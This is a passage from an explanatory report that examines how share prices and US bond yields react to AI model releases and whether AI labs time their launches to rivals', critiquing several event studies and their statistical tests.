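The first trading day after the release is therefore a better window. The Hang Seng Tech index of technology companies listed in Hong Kong fell by 4.37 per cent that day. If Zhipu normally moves one for one with the index, its abnormal return is

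−28.49 − (−4.37) = −24.1 per cent.

A young AI company's shares probably swing more than the index. With a sensitivity of 2, the expected return is −8.7 per cent and the abnormal return is −19.8 per cent. With a sensitivity of 3, the abnormal return is still −15.4 per cent. Under either assumption, a general fall in technology shares explains less than half of the loss.

The same adjustment supports Taboga's point about the conglomerates. On 17 July, Alibaba fell by 3.7 per cent and Tencent by 4.6 per cent. Both fell much more than over Taboga's two days, but about as much as the index.

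When the window ends matters at least as much as when it begins. Zhipu's shares fell another 19.56 per cent on Monday 20 July, the next trading day.

| Window, from close to close | Change in Zhipu's share price |
|---|---|
| 16 to 17 July | −28.5% |
| 15 to 17 July (Taboga) | −35.1% |
| 16 to 20 July | −42.5% |
| 15 to 20 July | −47.8% |

A researcher could reasonably defend any of these windows. Investors may have needed the weekend to try the model, or Monday's fall may have been panic selling that had little to do with K3.

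### Judging a single event

With only one event, there is no average to take across events, and a normal distribution is a poor guide to whether chance could produce a fall of 24 per cent, because share prices make extreme moves far more often than it predicts. For example, if Zhipu's abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 7 per cent, a normal distribution would put a fall this large at about one day in 3,600, which is implausibly rare for Zhipu's shares.

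A better method is to compare the event with the share's own past. The researcher calculates the abnormal return for every earlier window of the same length and counts how many were at least as bad. These earlier windows act as placebo dates, on which the event in question did not happen. If *k* of *N* past windows were at least as bad, then

probability of a fall this bad by chance = (*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

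Zhipu first traded on 8 January 2026, which gives about 125 daily returns before 17 July. If none of them was as bad as the return on 17 July, the probability that this day would be the worst by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.8 per cent. This is the lowest probability that so short a history can give, however large the fall.

According to reports in 每日经济新闻, including *港股大模型概念股走低 智谱跌近9%* (2026) and *港股大模型概念股震荡下挫，智谱、MINIMAX-W均跌超10%* (2026), Zhipu's shares were down by more than 7 per cent at some point on at least eight days between mid-March and 16 July. The largest fall was over 16 per cent, on 2 April. These are intraday figures and are not adjusted for movements in the wider market, so they can't replace the full calculation, but they suggest that 17 July was exceptional.

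But five of the eight days fell in June and July, so the shares were becoming more volatile. If only the last 30 trading days are a fair comparison, the probability can be no lower than 1 in 31, or 3.2 per cent.

MiniMax does much worse on this test. Its shares fell by 15.6 per cent on 17 July, the day of K3's release. 东方财富网's *MiniMax一度跌近19%* (2026) recorded a larger fall on 13 July, when there was no Kimi release. The shares fell by almost 19 per cent during that day and were still down by more than 17 per cent in mid-afternoon. The fall on 17 July could therefore have happened without K3.

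Even a very small probability would show only that something unusual happened to Zhipu on 17 July. On 9 July the company had announced a sale of up to 19.8 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, to raise about HK$31 billion. The shares closed at about HK$1,550 on the 16th, so investors who had bought in the sale were already losing money and may have been quick to sell. There was also good news on the 17th, an unconfirmed report that Zhipu's annual recurring revenue had reached $1 billion, four times the March figure. 张 thinks that K3 set off the fall, but that the deeper cause was investors' doubt that any lead in AI models lasts long enough to justify such a high valuation. That is still a form of payoff rivalry, but it concerns all of Zhipu's future competitors, and K3 only reminded investors of them.

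### A longer window and more firms

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, studied the DeepSeek release with a formal event study. The window covers the six trading days from 21 to 28 January 2025, and the expected returns account for the market, company size and the ratio of book value to market value. The main sample has 3,474 American companies and excludes those that supply AI. Zhao classed a company as exposed to generative AI if the subject came up on its earnings calls in 2023 or 2024, as it did for 733 companies. Over the window, the exposed companies' shares outperformed the others' by about 1.2 per cent.

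Among AI providers and hardware suppliers, the average abnormal return was −4.6 per cent. The fall in suppliers' share prices and the rise in users' share prices fit the third row of the table of predictions, in which good models need fewer chips, but they are weak evidence of rivalry between developers. Zhao's providers are Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla, and Zhao leaves 219 companies out of the main sample, nearly all of them makers of computers and electronics. The average therefore mostly reflects the returns of hardware companies.

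The longer window avoids choosing the day on which prices fell, but it includes more unrelated news. On 21 January, its first day, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and others to invest up to $500 billion in American AI data centres. That was good news for hardware suppliers, so their reaction to DeepSeek alone may have been worse than −4.6 per cent. The effect on companies that use AI is harder to guess. Taboga's window starts three days later, so it excludes the Stargate announcement.

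Trump had also taken office on 20 January and was threatening tariffs. Zhao found that companies that talked about tariffs or the presidential election did not show the same gain as those that talked about generative AI. The exposed companies also did no better in the six trading days before the release. These checks help, but the tariff and election tests would not detect an effect of Stargate, which concerned AI itself.

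The sample of 3,474 companies also contains less information than its size suggests, because all the share prices cover the same six days. If investors moved money from chips to software that week for any reason, hundreds of share prices would have moved together, and the usual formulas would count each one as independent evidence. Zhao's comparison with the preceding week partly addresses this, but it is only one placebo window. Repeating the comparison for every six-day window in the previous two years would show how often a gap of 1.2 per cent arises by chance.

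The exposed companies kept doing better for about a month after the window closed. Zhao takes this as a sign that investors had not overreacted. It could equally mean that these companies started 2025 well for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek.

### Averaging over many releases

Averaging over many releases reduces the influence of other news, because a war or an earnings season that coincides with one release will not coincide with the next. With 29 independent events, the random error in the average is less than a fifth of the error in a single event.

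Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, did this with 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 by other developers. They ranked American companies' exposure to AI by how closely their shares had moved with growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks. The usage data came from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to more than 400 models. From the day of a leading developer's release to five trading days later, the most exposed fifth of companies did 1.7 per cent better than the least exposed fifth. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, the difference was 0.9 per cent, significant only at the 10 per cent level. The reaction to other developers' releases was weaker.

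Some of the 1.7 per cent would have appeared without any release. In weeks with no release by the five leading developers, the most exposed companies still did 0.34 per cent better per week, or about 0.4 per cent over six trading days. The gap had also begun to open before the releases, perhaps because investors had heard that a model was coming or because developers tend to launch when enthusiasm for AI is already rising.

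Frequent releases leave few quiet days to use as placebo dates. The share data cover 108 weeks, or about 540 trading days, and 65 six-day windows would take up 390 of them if none overlapped. Where windows do overlap, the events are not independent, so the average is less precise than it would be with 65 independent events.

The larger limitation for studying races is that the exposed companies are not rival developers. The most exposed company in the S&P 500 is AppLovin, which sells software for advertising mobile apps, and the chipmaker AMD is among those with the most negative exposure. Borri and colleagues show that releases by leading developers change investors' views about who will gain from AI. A test of payoff rivalry would need to measure how one developer's shares react, on average, to its competitors' releases.

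### Developers without a share price

Until 2026 that test was nearly impossible, because few of the leading developers were publicly traded. When K3 came out, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and K3's developer, Moonshot, were all private. Google's AI laboratory belongs to Alphabet, whose share price depends far more on advertising than on the laboratory's work.

Researchers can instead look at the share prices of investors in the private companies, but the signal is faint and sometimes contradictory. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and also competes with it, so a successful Claude release raises the value of Alphabet's stake but threatens Alphabet's own models. Taboga also used futures contracts on Anthropic and OpenAI, which let traders on cryptocurrency exchanges bet on the companies' value before they went public. In the Kimi window, the Anthropic contracts fell by 1.8 per cent and the OpenAI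 contracts by 5.0 per cent. But few people trade such contracts, and their prices are not really comparable with share prices.

Zhipu and MiniMax changed this when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their main business is AI models, so their share prices are a fairly direct measure of what investors think a developer is worth. Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026, in what the Associated Press reported was the largest initial public offering on record. Researchers can now examine, for the first time, how a leading American developer's share price moves when its rivals release models.

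Researchers studying Anthropic's share price will have to wait for useful results. The shares rose by 17 per cent on their first day and were below the offer price within a week, according to Associated Press and Fortune reports, so their normal range of movement is wide and hard to estimate. The 11 trading days up to 4 December provide only 10 daily returns to compare an event with. Even if the shares had their worst day yet after an event, the ranking method would give a p-value of 1 in 11, or 9 per cent.

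A longer history of share prices would improve the evidence on payoff rivalry but not on the speed response or the safety response, because investors' fears about a developer's profits do not determine what it does next. Zhipu had spent 93 per cent of the money from its January listing by the end of June and was paying for further work by selling more shares. When its share price nearly halves, selling the same number of shares raises much less money, so a rival's success might slow it down, but fear of falling behind might also make it speed up.

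Anthropic and Google both released new models soon after K3. Taboga found no public evidence for some commentators' suspicion that American developers hold finished models in reserve for such moments. Share prices cannot show whether the two companies kept to their schedules or cut short their safety tests to launch sooner, because prices would look the same in either case.

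## Bond yields around thirty model releases

Most leading developers had no share price before 2026, but US government bonds have traded throughout the AI boom. If investors expect AI to transform the whole economy, news about it should change long-term interest rates as well as the value of technology companies. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, last revised July 2026) looks for changes in bond yields around 30 model release dates. It is the most careful event study of AI releases so far, and it shows that even 30 releases provide little independent evidence.

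### Why AI news should affect interest rates

A bond's yield is the annual return from buying the bond today and holding it until it matures. When people want to save more, they bid up the price of bonds and yields fall. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or to be dead by then. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish have therefore argued that long-term interest rates should rise if people expect transformative AI, whether they expect it to enrich them or kill them. Uncertainty has the opposite effect, because people who don't know what AI will do to their income may save more as a precaution.

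In a simplified form of the model that Andrews and Farboodi use,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + annual chance of an extreme outcome − allowance for uncertainty

Growth here means consumption growth, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ = 2, if investors raise their growth forecast from 2 to 3 per cent a year, the real interest rate rises by 2 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either human extinction or an abundance so complete that nobody needs savings. Bond prices cannot show which of the two investors expect, because money would be useless after either.

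Bonds have an advantage over shares for this purpose because a government bond's payments are fixed in advance. A share price depends on the company's future profits as well as on how much investors value future money.

### The fall in yields

The sample covers 31 major models that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released between November 2022 and December 2025. There are only 30 release dates because GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day. Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on US Treasury bonds changed from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it.

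Yields fell, on average by more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities. Yields also fell on TIPS, Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some outsiders see models early, and the evaluation group METR had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, but a week's notice would explain only part of that lead time.

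To separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast of when the first general AI system will appear moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, and the changes around the 13 were small enough to be due to chance.

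If good news about AI lowers yields, disappointing news should raise them, but yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were mildly good news. The probability on a different Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. This explanation is plausible, but nearly all of the increases date from 2022 and 2023, after which the forecast was too close to certainty to rise much further.

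Shares also reacted surprisingly little. Nvidia sells chips to several of the labs, yet the movement in its share price around releases was mostly no different from that around randomly chosen dates. The same was true of the S&P 500.

Other news could have lowered yields at the same time. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, two trading days before GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out, and investors rushed into Treasury bonds. Leaving out any one date barely changes the results, but the fall in yields is no longer statistically significant when some combinations of two or three dates are left out. At longer maturities, the fall remains significant when Andrews and Farboodi control for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

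### Thirty releases, ten separate windows

Each window covers 61 trading days, so 30 windows add up to 1,830 days, more than twice the number of trading days in the 38 months of the study. On 4 March 2025, seven windows were open: those for Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1. President Trump's announcement of sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025 fell inside four windows. A simple average over releases would therefore count the bond market's reaction to the tariffs four times.

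At most ten of the 30 releases have windows that don't overlap. With a shorter window of 15 days on either side, at most 13 do. The labs released models on six dates in 2023, seven in 2024 and 16 in 2025, but a year has only about 250 trading days, enough for four separate 61-day windows. More frequent releases therefore add hardly any independent evidence.

Andrews and Farboodi deal with the overlap by fitting a regression, a method they adopted from Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. Let α_*j* be the typical change in yields *j* trading days after a release, with negative *j* for days before it. The regression assumes that

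change in yield on day *t* = sum of α_*j* over all releases whose window includes day *t* + other news

For example, if a day comes five days after one release and ten days before another, its expected change is α₅ + α₋₁₀. The regression finds the α values that best fit all the days, and their sum from α₋₃₀ to α₃₀ is the total effect of a typical release.

This correction works if effects add up and are similar across releases, and both assumptions are doubtful. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and if investors learned the same thing from both models, the second release would have had little further effect. Differences between releases cause a subtler error. If two releases come a day apart, yields might fall by 10 basis points on the day of the first and not react at all to the second. A regression that allows for an effect on the release day and the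 day after will then estimate a fall of 6.7 basis points followed by a rebound of 3.3. No rebound took place, and the estimated total fall of 3.3 is smaller than the true average of 5. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge the problem and argue that an imperfect correction is better than none.

### Two tests of chance

Yields move every day for many reasons, so a fall around 30 dates may be luck. In the *permutation test*, the researcher replaces the real release dates with placebo dates, which are trading days picked at random with the same number in each calendar year, and reruns the regression. Repeating this 5,000 times shows how often random dates produce a change as extreme as the one around the real releases.

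The permutation test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is as good as random. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this rules out a speed response, in which labs speed up their next release when a rival brings out a model. If labs do respond this way, the test is invalid.

Suppose that the 30 releases come in 15 pairs because each lab's launch prompts a rival to launch almost at once. The two windows in a pair cover nearly the same days, so the sample contains only about 15 independent observations. The placebo dates are scattered, so each placebo sample contains nearly 30. The average yield change around the real releases is therefore about 1.4 times as variable as the placebo averages suggest. A fall that appears to be two standard deviations is only 1.4, and the probability of a change at least that large by chance is about 16 per cent rather than 5 per cent. The same error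 would arise without racing if labs launched together because they shared a product cycle or received the same new chips.

Andrews and Farboodi checked whether releases cluster on particular days of the week and found no significant pattern, although only two of the 30 dates were Fridays. But that check could not detect labs reacting to one another.

The *time-shift test* avoids the assumption. It keeps the release dates fixed, including any clusters, and slides the whole series of yields along the calendar by up to 199 trading days in either direction. If releases have no effect on yields, the real alignment should look like any of the shifted ones. Sliding by one day or by two gives almost the same result, so the 398 shifts are far from independent. To allow for this, the researcher calculates the p-value by counting the shifts with a more extreme result, adding one, dividing by 200 and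 doubling the answer. A p-value of 0.080 means that seven shifts produced a larger fall than the real dates.

This test requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to drop the eight release dates after 7 July 2025. It also assumes that daily changes in yields behaved the same way throughout the period, which is questionable because the Federal Reserve went from raising interest rates to cutting them.

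Both tests also need a correction for the number of bonds, because a researcher who tries many maturities will probably find a large change in one of them by chance. Andrews and Farboodi therefore compare the most extreme change across all maturities with the most extreme change in each placebo round. The table gives the corrected p-values. The last column doubles the smaller of the two, which they suggest for anyone who wants a single figure for both windows.

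| Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side | Both windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.078 |
| All releases, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Forecast moved earlier, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| Forecast moved earlier, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.060 |

For releases in general, the evidence is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only with the shorter window and the test that assumes labs don't react to one another. The evidence is stronger for releases that coincided with earlier forecasts, but it is still borderline under the time-shift test after accounting for both windows.

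The p-values are larger in the time-shift test, which allows for racing. Racing could explain the gap between the tests, but so could the time-shift test's smaller set of releases or its different assumption about yields.

A further test ranks the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved. With the shorter window, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.6 for ten-year TIPS, and the corrected p-value across all the bonds is 0.003. With the longer window, the p-value is 0.441. The 0.003 is probably too low because the test treats each release as a separate observation. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day, so both releases have almost the same change in yields and in the forecast.

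### Open models and the choice of events

The four labs in the sample all keep the parameters of their flagship models secret. Björkegren asked what happens if the list also includes open-weight models. The expanded list has 24 closed and 23 open models from late 2022 to August 2025. Many of the open ones come from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds fell by 17.6 basis points for closed releases and rose by 12.8 for open ones. Andrews and Farboodi had also found a fall in yields around closed releases. When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect was close to zero.

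A list with three closed models for every open one would therefore give an average fall of ten basis points, and a list with equal numbers would give a fall of about two. Both lists are defensible. Andrews and Farboodi chose the labs that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard most consistently, which makes sense if releases of the most capable models provide the most new information. But this choice leaves out nearly all open models, so their result may be specific to closed ones. When they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek as a check, yields still fell around the releases that coincided with earlier forecasts, though the result was less statistically significant.

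It is harder to say whether investors distinguish open models from closed ones. Björkegren also divided the releases by the model's score, its distance from the best model of the day and the direction of the Metaculus forecast, and split the open models into Chinese and others. None of these divisions made a consistent difference, whereas the gap between open and closed releases had a p-value below 0.01 for 30-year bonds. With five ways of dividing the releases, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be about 5 per cent if the five were independent. That is fairly reassuring, especially as the study set out to test openness. But in placebo runs, Björkegren's 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 91 or 92 per cent of the time, so the standard errors are a little too small.

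Both studies use the same Metaculus question, but the direction of the forecast matters a great deal in one and not at all in the other.

Overlap is an even bigger problem with 47 releases. OpenAI released the closed model o1 on 5 December 2024, and Meta released the open model Llama 3.3 the next day. Their 31-day windows share 30 days, so the data cannot separate a fall in yields caused by o1 from a rise caused by Llama. The regression has to estimate the difference between open and closed models from releases that are further apart, and there are few of those.

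Even the release dates of some models are uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi give 30 January 2025 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, moved the date to 11 December 2024 based on Google's records. In a study covering 30 days on either side of each release, this correction would replace more than half the days in the model's window.

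The list of releases also changed between versions of the paper. In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024, counted DeepSeek among the leading labs and took the median change in yields instead of fitting a regression. They dated Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024 in that version and to 15 May in the later one. Yields fell in both versions, but the implied change in investors' beliefs per release is about half as large in the later one.

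If releases bring important news, yields should move more than usual around them, in either direction. In the earlier version, the typical change was ordinary in size and only its direction was unusual, which was the opposite of what Andrews and Farboodi had expected. A run of ordinary changes mostly in the same direction is easier to attribute to luck, or to a general trend, than a run of large ones.

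Christensen and Rudebusch avoided most of the overlap by using shorter windows of three days around 26 releases. In those windows, four estimates of the natural real interest rate, the rate after inflation that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points, or about one basis point per release. Andrews and Farboodi also found a decline, but a much larger one. Some of the difference is expected, because a three-day window would miss a decline that began two weeks before the release.

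### Why yields might fall

If the fall is real, the simple model implies that releases made investors expect slower growth, or consider extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. With γ = 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases that comes to 1.47 points, a large revision for an economy whose consumption usually grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year. If extreme outcomes instead account for the whole effect, their annual probability fell by 2.93 percentage points, so investors must have thought them at least that likely beforehand. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and regard the model's assumptions as implausible.

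Yields could also fall even if investors are optimistic about AI. If the profits from AI go mostly to wealthy people, who save a large share of what they gain, some of the extra savings will go into Treasury bonds. AI may also make shareholders richer while ordinary workers expect to earn less and so save more. Total growth could then rise while yields fall.

Faster growth could also make government debt safer. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points less each year for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the opposite effect, which makes the debt easier to pay. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), use the Office's rules of thumb to calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would lower Treasury yields by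 about 70 basis points if markets took full account of it. On that basis, the nine-basis-point fall they estimate for ten-year bonds over 15 days would need only about 0.013 points of extra growth per release, a much more believable revision than the one in the simple model.

Some evidence counts against the debt explanation. If investors had come to think the government was less likely to default, the price of insurance against default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in it. The bond manager PIMCO combines the two optimistic accounts in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*. It expects AI to lower rates for some years through precautionary saving and better government finances, even if AI raises growth later.

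None of these accounts explains why open models should have the opposite effect. Björkegren suggests, though no one has tested it, that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems, and that these companies borrow to do so, which pushes interest rates up.

### What bond yields can reveal about racing

Björkegren mentions that markets could be responding to a "race" between open and closed systems. That is, investors may care which kind of AI advances faster, whether or not the developers of one kind react to the other.

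Bond yields also do not measure payoff rivalry. The US Treasury pays its bondholders the same amount whichever lab wins, so yields might not change even if a release moved half of OpenAI's customers to Google. If investors feared that Chinese progress would hurt the American economy, yields might react differently to Chinese models. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between the reactions to Chinese open models and other open models, but the two groups together included only 23 releases, so only a large difference would have been detectable.

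The safety response is even harder to detect from bond yields. A lab that skipped a month of testing to launch sooner would affect yields only if investors knew about it and thought it changed the prospects of the whole economy.

Racing matters for interpreting the bond studies because it would make their events less independent than they look. A researcher who wants to know whether AI releases move interest rates must therefore first find out whether labs time their releases to their rivals', which only the release dates can show.

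## Do AI developers time their releases to their rivals'?

If developers release models faster because a rival has advanced, one lab's launch should make another lab's launch more likely soon afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, one week after Anthropic's latest model. Such pairs are easy to find, but the leading labs release models so often that some launches will fall close together by chance. A test therefore has to compare the number of close launches with the number expected by chance.

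### Modelling a response

A hazard model estimates the chance that something happens today, given that it hasn't happened yet. For an AI lab, this chance depends partly on the time since its own last release. It is low just after a launch and rises as the next model nears completion. If labs respond to each other, the chance should also jump when a rival releases a model, and then fade. Seismologists model aftershocks in a similar way, with each earthquake raising the chance of more for a while. Statisticians call this a self-exciting process. For lab A, the two parts add up to

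chance of a release today = *h*(days since A's last release) + sum over rivals' releases of *k* × e^(−days since that release / τ)

Here *h* is A's daily chance of releasing on its own schedule, *k* is the jump in that chance after a rival's launch, and τ sets how long the jump lasts. Suppose *h* is 1 per cent, *k* is 2 percentage points and τ is 5 days. A's chance of releasing is then 2.6 per cent one day after a rival's launch and 1.3 per cent after ten days. Each rival launch leads to about 0.09 extra releases by A, or one for every 11 launches. If *k* is zero, A ignores its rivals' launches, and if *k* is negative, A avoids their dates.

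Estimating all of this reliably would take far more releases than the leading labs make in a year. A simpler test is to assume that a release is equally likely on any day and check whether short gaps between releases are more common than that assumption implies.

### Fifteen gaps in 2025

The release dates that Andrews and Farboodi used in their study of bond yields provide a small example. They list 16 dates in 2025, from 30 January to 11 December, for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The gaps between them, in days, are 1, 17, 7, 3, 26, 20, 38, 48, 27, 2, 53, 44, 5, 1 and 23. They add up to 315 days, so the mean is 21. (Pooling several years would be misleading, because short gaps would bunch together in 2025 simply because labs had begun to release more often.)

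Four of the 15 gaps between releases were three days or shorter. If releases came at random, at the same average rate of one every 21 days, about 13 per cent of gaps would be that short, or two out of 15.

| First release | Second release | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 30 January | OpenAI's o3-mini, 31 January | 1 day |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 27 February | 3 days |
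| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August | OpenAI's GPT-5, 7 August | 2 days |
| xAI's Grok 4.1, 17 November | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November | 1 day |

Random dates would produce four or more short gaps about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a response. The evidence is weaker still if gaps of up to a week are counted. There were six of those, but random dates would produce about four on average, and six or more nearly a quarter of the time.

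The spread of the gaps doesn't suggest a response either. If one launch prompted others, launches would come in bursts separated by long gaps, and the standard deviation of the gaps would be larger than their mean. For random dates the two are about equal. Here the standard deviation is 18 days, slightly less than the mean.

OpenAI made the second release in three of the four short gaps. This could be chance rather than a habit of responding to rivals, because OpenAI released the most models and six of the 15 gaps end with one of its launches. Four gaps picked at random would include three or more of those six about one time in seven.

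The example can rule out a very strong response but not a moderate one. If labs answered half of all releases within three days, there would be eight or nine short gaps, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be about 2 per cent. A result significant at the 5 per cent level would need at least five short gaps. Even if responses doubled the number of short gaps, a sample of 15 gaps would include five or more only 37 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take roughly 60 gaps, or nearly four years of releases at the pace of 2025.

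The test also detects only quick responses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. No lab can train such a model in three days, so one that responds that quickly must be releasing a model it had already finished or nearly finished. A lab that responded to a rival by speeding up its research would release the result months later, and a count of short gaps would miss it.

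### Which releases count

The result depends on which models the list includes and how it dates them. Christensen and Rudebusch's corrected date for Gemini 2.0 Flash removes the first short gap. The list also omits OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, although Epoch AI counts it among the models that set a record on its capabilities index. It omits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, as well.

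| List of 2025 releases | Gaps | Three days or less | Expected by chance | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15 | 4 | 2.0 | 13% |
| Without Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 | 3 | 1.8 | 25% |
| With o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 5 | 2.5 | 10% |
| With both changes | 16 | 4 | 2.3 | 18% |

Adding OpenAI's o3 creates a fifth short gap, but only because OpenAI itself had released GPT-4.1 two days earlier, so this gap is not evidence of rivalry between labs.

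Other researchers select and date releases differently. Björkegren added open-weight models from OpenAI and Google but left out Moonshot, MiniMax and two other Chinese labs because they had made fewer major releases for English-speaking users. Borri and colleagues excluded xAI from their group of leading developers and dated one model by its technical paper. Epoch dates Gemini 2.5 Pro six days later than Andrews and Farboodi do, a large discrepancy in a test that counts gaps of three days.

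A longer list of releases would provide more data but not necessarily a better test, because when launches are more frequent, each close pair is weaker evidence of deliberate timing. The commentator Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, counted 24 flagship releases from seven labs in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026 alone. At the 2026 rate, there is a launch about every eight days, and chance alone would make nearly a third of the gaps between launches three days or shorter.

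### Should a race produce clusters?

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) presents a model in which developers time their releases to their rivals'. Two firms each develop an AI system that improves at a slowing rate, and each chooses when to release it. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, so each firm wants to launch just before its rival but also to wait for a better product. In Qi's main example, the first firm gets 70 per cent of the market. A firm with no rival would release after 2.4 units of time, but competition brings the first release forward to 0.38. Qi concludes that both firms release at that moment, and so predicts that major AI releases will cluster.

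That conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the payoffs. If both firms release at 0.38, they split the market for a poor product, and each earns about 0.15. A firm that expected its rival to release then could earn about 0.21 by waiting until 2.4, because it would have a much better product, though only 30 per cent of the market. One early release and one late one is therefore the more likely outcome. Qi gets the same pattern when one firm develops faster than the other, with the faster firm releasing first and the slower one waiting. Labs with a strong incentive to be first may therefore still launch far apart, so a lack of clusters would not show that they aren't racing.

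Qi's "most striking confirmation" is November 2025, when Qi says four frontier models came out within six days. The four launches actually span 12 days, from GPT-5.1 on the 12th to Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. At the 2025 release rate, random dates would produce four launches within 12 days in roughly one year out of four. Qi also picked out this cluster after it had happened.

Another prediction is that gaps between releases shrink as more firms reach the frontier. Qi points out that 29 months separated OpenAI's GPT-3 from GPT-3.5, and only four months separated GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. This fits the prediction, but OpenAI also gained money, chips and customers over those years, and would probably have released models more often even without rivals.

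### Schedules, conferences and shared methods

A lab's own product cycle can create a series of close launches. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, used Epoch's benchmark data to measure how long labs usually take to beat their own best scores. The median is 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta. These figures measure the time between record scores rather than launches, but they suggest that several labs work on a cycle of about three months.

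If two labs release models at the same regular interval and once launch two days apart, they will launch two days apart in every later cycle, even if they ignore each other. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept exactly to their median release intervals, the gap between their launches would shift by only about nine days per cycle. A researcher who saw several near-coincidences in a row would be counting one coincidence several times.

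To allow for the labs' individual schedules, a researcher can keep the gaps between each lab's own releases but shift each lab's calendar by a random amount, moving any date that passes the end of the year around to the start. For the 2025 list, this gives an average of 1.8 pairs of releases by different labs within three days of each other, compared with the four observed. The result is about the same as with random dates, so individual schedules don't explain the four pairs any better.

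Sliding the calendars does not control for causes that affect every lab at once, such as holidays and developer conferences. None of the 30 dates in Andrews and Farboodi's full list falls between 12 December and 29 January, and if labs avoid those seven weeks, they crowd their launches into the rest of the year. The 2025 example avoids this problem because it covers only the period between the year's first and last release. Conferences can also bring launches close together. Anthropic launched Claude 4 at its own conference on 22 May 2025, two days after Google's annual conference opened. Companies book such events months ahead, so the date is weak evidence of how Anthropic reacted to what Google announced that week.

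Launches can also cluster when several labs receive new chips in the same quarter or take up the same new method. OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch found that the record on its index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Between 31 January and 25 March 2025, four labs released reasoning models: OpenAI's o3-mini, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5. The other three labs may have hurried because they feared OpenAI, or they may have learned from a competitor what works, like the drug companies in Krieger's study.

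### Reacting early, or staying away

The self-exciting model assumes that the lab that launches second is reacting to the first. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex minutes after Anthropic released its own coding model (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model*). According to the news site ForkLog, both companies had planned to launch at the same time that day, and Anthropic moved its launch forward by 15 minutes. If that is right, Anthropic was the one that changed its plans, but the release times would suggest that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic. Why the original times matched is unknown.

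Some of the 2025 pairs could have a similar explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4.1 were modest updates that came out just before two major new models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Qi's model predicts that a firm with only a marginal improvement will release it quickly, before rivals close the gap. Anthropic and xAI may have heard that something bigger was coming and launched first. This is speculation, but if it is right, a model that looks only for reactions after a rival's launch would misidentify which labs were reacting.

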